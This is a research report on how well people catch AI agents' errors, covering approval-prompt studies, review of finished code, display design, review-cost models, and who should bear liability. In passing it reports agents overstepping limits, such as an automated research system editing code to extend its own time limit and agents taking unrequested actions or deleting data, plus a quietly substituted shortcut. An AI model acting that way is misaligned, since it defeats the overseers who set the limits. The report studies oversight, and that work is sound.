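In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents caught from about one in seven to three in five of the errors they were shown. This share is called the detection rate. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early and whose work researchers can test objectively.

Ordinary usage data can't show what share of an agent's errors people catch, because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97 per cent of the actions for which it asks permission, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests carelessness but doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of actions if only one in a thousand were dangerous. To measure how many errors people catch, researchers need to know where the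 errors are, which is simplest if they plant the errors themselves.

### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. As they worked, an agent asked them to approve its actions. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers refused, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent.

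Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

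Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so the two together would have caught 943 and missed 110.

These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted a database. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could destroy her own work. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, so the experiment could understate or overstate how often developers catch errors. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It does not report how often the testers or the software refused safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have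 a detection rate of 100 per cent.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

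People outside the software industry did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones and still let the agent complete 94 per cent of the necessary ones.

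Even that figure may be too low, because not every excessive action was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The detection rate rises to 68 per cent when the phone call is excluded.

These people probably did so much better than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. They read a plain description of each action, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, while the testers had to interpret a command. They also made 18 decisions in a few minutes instead of dozens over a coding session. And they should have refused more than a third of the actions they saw, whereas each tester saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. People are generally worse at spotting rare things. The building firm's invoice agent, with two wrong payments in 200, is closer to the testers' situation in this respect,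 although its owner would be reading about suppliers and sums of money rather than interpreting commands.

Yan also tested whether people could make these decisions in advance. Another 35 participants chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Overall they blocked about 40 per cent of excessive actions, a smaller share than people who had set no rules, though Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. Participants reported a strong sense of control in every version of the experiment.

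### Is it fatigue?

Anthropic's engineers blame "approval fatigue", which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Many users also avoid some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

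Some of these users later regret it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to decide. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" agrees to run whatever is in that file, but the prompt does not show its contents. People mainly report problems, so these numbers do not measure how often skipping the prompts goes badly.

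Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have expected any prompt to matter.

A survey of 203 developers gives another reason to doubt that careless people are the main problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often the developers approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one type. The figure was almost the same, 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. These developers seem to treat the code as their responsibility and the approval prompt as an interruption,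 but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

The survey relies on developers' self-reports, and its sample does not represent all developers. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and rushed responses.

### Finding silent errors in finished work

Reviewing finished work leaves more time to think than answering a prompt does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review an agent's work by giving 36 people who knew basic Python six short programming tasks each. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code contained a silent error that passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did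 not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a usable result. They had little trouble with the visible failures, but those would have been hard to miss because participants could not move on until their code passed the checks.

The researchers measured oversight in three ways because they suspected that the measures would disagree:

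- **Perceived oversight** is how well people think they have checked. Participants rated their confidence in the result and how thoroughly they had examined it.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people can be seen doing, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the error.

The measures disagreed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, so an observer would have said they were supervising the agent. The table below shows where the participants went wrong.

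| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the error, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
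| The participant fixed the error | 28 |

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and a refund of the same amount would have seen it immediately, because the balance should have been zero. But to think of that test, she had to suspect that the agent might have mishandled refunds. Asking the agent to "check the code" could look like supervision but still leave her with no idea what might be wrong.

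Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed an error. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 errors they missed. On average, they were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one. This changed little after they saw the results of their first three tasks, although the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second.

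People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when compared with their own usual rating. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they dealt with the silent error, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself.

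Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. People who often handed work to AI agents were not clearly better at catching the agents' mistakes.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

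The overall rate of 39 per cent depends on which errors the researchers chose to plant. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the errors in the refund task but only 8 per cent in the hardest task. The tasks were also short and had no consequences, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because they "felt low stakes".

### Would a clearer display help?

If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to follow, a better summary should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

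In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed but still did not get the right answer.

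The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the process, and an agent can follow a sensible plan but still make a mistake such as copying the wrong price.

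For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with this display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, too small a change to mean much in a study of this size. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from accepting more of the right ones.

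The new display also raised people's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display to 4.8. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. A tick appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was mistaken. For the building firm's owner, a monthly summary with 200 green ticks might be worse than a plain list if the agent that made the payments also awarded the ticks.

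### Are users saving their attention for what matters?

Some researchers take a kinder view of people who do not check everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, and then reviewed the result with four shortcuts:

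- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness, because an agent can produce more work than anyone could read. Their interviews show how developers think about checking, but the researchers did not watch developers work or count the errors they missed.

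Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so more than 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still actively monitor the agent in some form.

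This may be right, but not every interruption catches an error. By Anthropic's classification, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Part of the increase may also come from users who have turned off approval prompts, since they can no longer refuse an action beforehand and have to interrupt to stop it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different, from the start, from those who try the product a few times.

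Reading less would be sensible if people still paid attention when the stakes were high. Most of what agents do is fairly harmless. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. People also seem to take the stakes into account. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36 per cent of developers often let an agent connect to the internet or outside tools without close review, while 21 per cent often let it read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, found that how closely people checked an agent's work depended on the risk, the importance of the task and their trust in the agent.

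Salerno and colleagues also found that time pressure affected how closely people looked, and a deadline does not make a command any safer. Other evidence suggests that people often save their attention in the wrong places:

- Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review. The figure was 43 per cent for those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much people used agents.
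- Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.
- Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not make up for it with more safeguards.
- In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. Exactly as many let it add $12 of travel insurance.

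The shortcuts work least well on silent errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent error passed the automatic checks, so a developer who relied on passing tests would have accepted all of them. The fourth shortcut leads people to do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month before. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

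A longer-term objection, made by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that long use of agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. A habit that saves effort now could therefore leave people less able to check agents' work later. They base this on earlier research, not a new experiment. The Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with their argument, as is the finding that programmers' skill mattered more than their experience with agents. But none of these experiments on software agents followed the same people long enough to measure a decline in skill.

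### What people are better at checking

People seem much more willing to challenge an agent's plan than its actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual actions. A rejected plan was not necessarily wrong, since the user may have changed her mind or preferred another approach. But she is reading the plan and can compare it with what she wanted.

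This matches how people divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned stopping a risky or destructive command. A good plan still doesn't protect against errors if the agent departs from it or carries it out badly.

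People can also contribute when they know something about the subject that the software does not. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected only 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' errors that somebody noticed. The errors the person detected often needed scientific judgement or a look at the results, especially as charts, while the agents tended to find problems in code and logs. The person might have detected more if the agents had not found some errors first.

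Anthropic's testers added only six catches to the software's 937, probably because recognising a dangerous command requires little knowledge of what the user wants. A person is more useful as a second checker when she looks for a different kind of mistake from the software. Knowing the subject also seems to help once something has gone wrong. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those led by experts in the task still ended in a verified success, compared with 4 per cent of those led by novices. An AI model judged both expertise and success.

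The building firm's owner would therefore probably do well at reviewing a list of the suppliers the agent planned to pay this month, because she would know if she was disputing the roofers' bill or if a job had not started yet. She would do worse at answering 200 similar prompts, or at finding a duplicate in a summary where every line looked normal. If the agent planned two wrong payments a month, she would stop about one every four months at the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, and more than one a month at the rate of Yan's participants. Neither experiment involved invoices, so her own rate could be quite different, and she could not judge it by how sure she felt that she had checked properly.

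## What would a user need to do the job, and what would it cost?

A user who has to catch an agent's errors needs to know what can go wrong and be able to see what the agent has done, direct it, and step in before it does damage. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, call these conditions knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh find that companies tend to build the buttons first, since a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done.

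Even a user who has everything she needs must spend time checking the agent's work. If the agent is fairly accurate, she may spend a working day checking for each error she catches.

### Before, during and after the agent's work

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. The tasks they describe involve videos of fruit flies.

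Before an agent starts, the user can steer it by setting limits and giving instructions. The laboratory's researchers debated how detailed the instructions should be. With a short prompt, the agent was given the goal, the data and the desired output, and had to work out the method itself. A long prompt also included intermediate steps and file conventions, but somebody had to anticipate what the agent would need. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt and cost more to run with the long one. The building firm's owner has the same choice. She could tell her agent to pay all valid invoices, or she could list every disputed bill, staged payment and supplier whose reminders look like new invoices, though writing that list could take as much work as paying some of the invoices herself.

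While the agent works, the user needs a few signs that would show her if something is going wrong. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they did not, something had gone wrong early on. But the graph could look right even if every label was off by one video frame, an error that can happen because Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. The team examined results after each run rather than watching the agents live, so the example suggests what a live display should include, but not how well anyone would use it.

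After the agent finishes, the user can audit both the result and how the agent reached it. In another task, the agent was supposed to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead, and its answer happened to be close enough to pass. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. Such a review can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour.

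All the fieldwork comes from one laboratory, so it shows how errors can go unnoticed but not how often they do. Most users would know less and have less time than the laboratory's staff, who know the subject and test agents as part of their job.

### How the Dagstuhl framework differs

A second framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor, a person must have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and there must be a workable action to take.

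This largely overlaps with Passi and Singh's four conditions but separates seeing from noticing and understanding. The distinction is useful because each failure needs a different remedy. The provider could fix the owner's monthly summary by adding the missing delivery details. Some programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues ran a test that exposed the error but still did not recognise it. More information would not obviously have helped them.

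The two frameworks also start from different people. Passi and Singh start with the individual user and discuss at length how she can steer the agent beforehand. Gaube and colleagues start with overseers whom an organisation has deliberately appointed and trained. In their framework, one person checks individual outputs, a second layer of developers looks for patterns over time, and compliance staff form a third layer. A builder with a $20 subscription has no developers or compliance staff of her own to support her checking.

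Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a user could work under all the right conditions and still be ineffective. They tried their framework on four cases, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. Applying it to the hiring case showed that two appointed overseers might each leave the work to the other. The cases tested whether the framework was usable but did not test whether it reduced errors. Gaube and colleagues leave open when it is reasonable to give people the job at all.

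### The price of a caught error

Suppose an agent takes N actions, a proportion p of them are wrong, and the reviewer's detection rate is d. On average, she will catch Npd errors and miss Np(1 − d). If each review takes time t, she spends Nt in total, or t/(pd) per error caught.

The building firm makes 1,000 payments in five months. The table is based on three assumptions: the owner spends two minutes reviewing each payment, her time is worth $30 an hour, and she catches 39 per cent of the errors. That detection rate comes from the experiment with Python code, so it is only an illustration when applied to invoices.

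| | 1% of payments wrong | 0.1% of payments wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 1 |
| Review time | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| Errors caught, on average | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| Errors missed, on average | 6.1 | 0.61 |
| Review time per caught error | 8.5 hours | 85 hours |
| Loss per error at which review breaks even | $256 | $2,564 |

The last row comes from comparing the cost of a review, here $1, with its average benefit. If catching an error prevents a loss of L, reviewing an action saves pdL on average, so the review is worthwhile when pdL is more than $1.

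False alarms add to that cost. If the owner wrongly questions 2 per cent of the correct payments and spends 15 minutes sorting out each one, she loses another five hours. The break-even loss then rises to about $295 at the higher error rate and $2,950 at the lower. She would also have about five false alarms for every real error at the higher rate, and about 51 at the lower. With that many false alarms, she might reasonably start to assume that anything odd has an innocent explanation.

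Whether the review is worthwhile depends heavily on who else might notice the mistake. If suppliers eventually return nearly all the money, so that a wrong payment of $4,200 costs the owner $210 on average, checking every payment costs more than it saves, even at the higher error rate. If only the owner would ever notice, L is the full $4,200, and checking is worthwhile at both error rates.

### Why better agents make checking dearer

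When the error rate falls to a tenth, catching each error takes ten times as much review time. Even so, the better agent with no review at all would let through only one error in 1,000 payments, whereas the worse one would let through six despite 33 hours of checking. But if the contract still requires the owner to check every payment, each error caught now takes 85 hours of work, and few people would do it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

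Better agents might not reduce total harm if people give them more to do. If an agent's error rate falls to a tenth of what it was but it handles ten times as many payments, it makes as many mistakes as before, and its owner has ten times as many payments to review.

The table also assumes that she checks just as carefully whatever the error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the reviewer choose how long to look. In his model, a sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of work later. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to unwind if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong. If the agent gets about 8.5 per cent wrong, the reviewer should spend about 11.5 minutes on each draft, and she will miss errors in 0.85 per cent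 of them. If the agent improves to 0.85 per cent, she should stop checking, and the same share of drafts will go out with errors. The improvement saves her time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only if the agent's error rate falls further.

This result depends on one assumption about how the chance of finding an error grows with time, and Lijo found that it holds only roughly, or not at all, under other assumptions. His finding about misplaced trust is more robust. With a fairly error-prone agent, someone who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a task at first, but is 33.5 minutes worse off once the extra errors are counted. Someone who is ten times too suspicious loses only seven minutes.

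An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much work it will create for a reviewer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. If each review took two minutes, the difference over 1,000 payments would be more than three hours.

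A slower review can take less time per error caught if it catches more errors. In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants took 525 seconds per answer with the checklist and 391 with the flowchart. But they caught more wrong answers with the checklist, so they spent about 20 minutes reviewing for each one caught, compared with 25 for the flowchart. A written summary with links to the evidence did about as well as the checklist, at 19 minutes. Participants were thinking aloud and the tasks differed, so these differences are only suggestive.

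### The irony of automation

The formulas treat the detection rate as fixed, but it may fall as people rely on automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to take over when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than normal running, even though she has had less practice than before. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no chance to prepare this way.

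Watching for rare faults is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

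Mitchell and colleagues, including Passi, apply this to AI agents in their 2026 paper and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of the argument has direct support. Attention flags, people accept wrong suggestions from machines, and unused skills fade in other kinds of work, perhaps including colonoscopy. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though writing an essay is not supervising an agent.

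The rest is inference. The most worrying and most speculative suggestion is that if companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents whose reports discourage scrutiny.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They answer that following an agent through a long plan is harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it does not show that people cannot learn. The programmers in the Python experiment caught more silent errors in the second half than in the first, after seeing their earlier results. Users of an invoice agent seldom get such feedback on what they missed.

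If the owner's skills do fade as errors become rarer, both changes will increase the time she needs to catch each error. If the error rate fell to 0.1 per cent and her detection rate dropped from 39 to 20 per cent, she would spend 167 hours for each error she caught.

### Which remedies help?

**Reviewing plans** gives the user fewer and better decisions to make. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) noticed that people who found a mistake at the end of a long task had to trace it to its source, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. Their model adds checks during the task where these are likely to save time overall. In a test with 48 people, it cut the time to finish by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. The benefit should be greatest when one mistake spoils the later steps, as in planning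 a trip. Most invoices don't depend on each other, so the owner would gain less.

**Random sampling** saves time overall, but not per error caught. If the owner reviews 100 of the 1,000 payments, she spends a tenth of the time and catches a tenth as many errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula in which partial review makes sense only if errors spread from one action to the next. Otherwise the user should review everything or nothing, depending on whether the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. The formula counts no harm from reviewed actions, so it overstates the value of review when the reviewer misses most errors.

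Sampling is more useful for finding out how good the agent is. By a rule that Lijo uses, if the owner checks about 300 payments and finds no errors, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all payments are wrong. But the rule assumes that she never misses an error. If she catches only 39 per cent of errors, she needs about 770 clean reviews, which would take nearly 26 hours at two minutes each.

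**Checking where errors are likely** reduces the time it takes to catch each one. If half the errors were in the 100 payments to new suppliers, reviewing only those would take 1.7 hours per catch. Software can narrow the search much further. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food assistance programme, assumes that 80 per cent of the AI's flags are real errors and that human reviewers correct 80 per cent of those. On the same assumptions, the owner would spend about three minutes per catch.

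Reviewing only flagged cases misses the kinds of error that the software cannot recognise. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions met their target when staff reviewed only flagged cases, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect. When staff also did some ordinary review of unflagged cases, 27 met it. The owner should therefore still check a few unflagged payments.

**Spending limits** reduce the loss from each error, even when nobody is paying attention. A limit on single payments needs a limit on the total as well, or many small mistakes could add up. A cap that the bank applies to the card is safer than one that exists only in the agent's instructions, because an agent may try to change its own limits. Passi and Singh recount that when an automated research system from Sakana AI ran experiments past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

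**Delays and undo** reduce the harm from errors discovered late. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down where stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for most invoices. If the agent held each payment for three days, the owner or a supplier would have time to object. But a delay helps only if somebody or something checks for errors in the meantime, and suppliers may mind waiting. Some actions, such as sending an email that accuses a supplier of fraud, cannot really be undone.

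**Practice and planted errors** are meant to protect the detection rate. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices them. This would give the owner a rough estimate of her detection rate, since catching 8 of 20 planted errors would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting it. Telling the reviewer in advance that some errors are planted, and revealing them afterwards, might prevent that loss of trust. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against them.

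### Is an assigned duty realistic?

Before a contract or an employer makes somebody responsible for catching an agent's errors, these questions should have answers:

1. Does she know the task well enough to recognise a wrong action?
2. Does what she sees contain the evidence of the error?
3. Does she have enough time, meaning the number of actions multiplied by the minutes that a proper review takes?
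4. Can she stop or reverse the action once she finds a problem?
5. Has anybody measured how many errors people in her position catch, and is the number they would miss acceptable?
6. Does the loss she would prevent justify the cost of checking, including false alarms?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the user cannot do the job as described. Nobody knows whether she can do it without an answer to the fifth.

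The owner's monthly summary fails the second question. Attaching every invoice and delivery note would fix that, but she would then need nearly seven hours a month to review 200 payments, and she would still find mistakes only after the money had been paid. It would be more realistic to have her approve payments above $2,000, with the documents attached, after software has checked for duplicates. If there were ten of those a month, she would need about 20 minutes.

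## Who should hold the duty when users cannot discharge it?

The duty to catch an error should usually go to whoever can most easily prevent that kind of error. For a duplicate payment or an unwanted deletion, that is more often a company than the user. The user should remain responsible for catching errors that only she can recognise, such as a payment on a bill she is disputing. Current law does not generally divide the duty this way, and there are serious objections to doing so.

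### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology, because the nearest human takes the blame when the whole system fails.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled the core. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but they were working from wrong information. A bookkeeper is in much the same position when the summary they receive leaves out the details that would reveal a duplicate.

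In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was unlikely to be at fault. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

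Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but she points out that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. For example, a user who clicked "approve" might never ask for a refund. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an AI system that left them six, four, two or one possible intervention. Participants did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible when they had fewer options.

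Moral crumple zones do not form after every accident. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident.

Her concern rests on an old principle in ethics that nobody can have a duty to do what she is unable to do. Applied strictly, the principle would mean that the building firm owner has no duty to find a duplicate that her summary doesn't show, whatever her contract requires. The contract could still require her to pay for the duplicate, because she is able to pay.

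The principle has a weakness, because people can cause their own inability. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot brake, but he could have stopped to rest. Baum and colleagues therefore hold people answerable for precautions they could have taken earlier. They also distinguish an oversight role that someone actually fills from one that exists only on paper. An owner who switched off the duplicate warnings could not use the excuse that she had no way to see duplicates. Even a good excuse shows only that the duty should not be hers, and deciding who should hold it instead takes a separate argument.

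### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss whenever doing so costs less than the harm.

In the duplicate invoice example, using invented figures, the agent pays a $4,200 bill twice an average of once every five years and nobody returns the money, so the average loss is $70 a month. To look for duplicates, the owner would have to open the documents behind 200 payments a month, which would take nearly seven hours and cost about $200 of her time. That isn't worth doing for duplicates alone. The provider should do the checking if it can run an automatic comparison for $5 a month per customer.

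Under the standard liability caps, the provider may have no reason to include the check. If it owes at most $240 for a mistake that happens every five years, preventing the mistake saves it no more than $4 a month. It would therefore lose at least $1 a month on a $5 check worth up to $70 to its customer. The customer could in theory offer to pay for the check, but she can't negotiate the terms and may not know whether the product already includes one.

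Providers usually reply that they cannot see the customer's context. This is the best argument for leaving some of the duty with users, but it does not apply to every safeguard. A provider can compare invoice numbers, or hold a deletion for two days, without knowing what the customer wanted.

Users might also grow careless if someone else paid for every mistake. Insurers deal with this by making customers pay the first part of each loss, and a provider could do the same. If the owner paid the first $200 of any wrong payment, she would still have a reason to set sensible limits. The same argument applies to providers, since a company that pays almost nothing for its product's errors has little financial reason to look for them.

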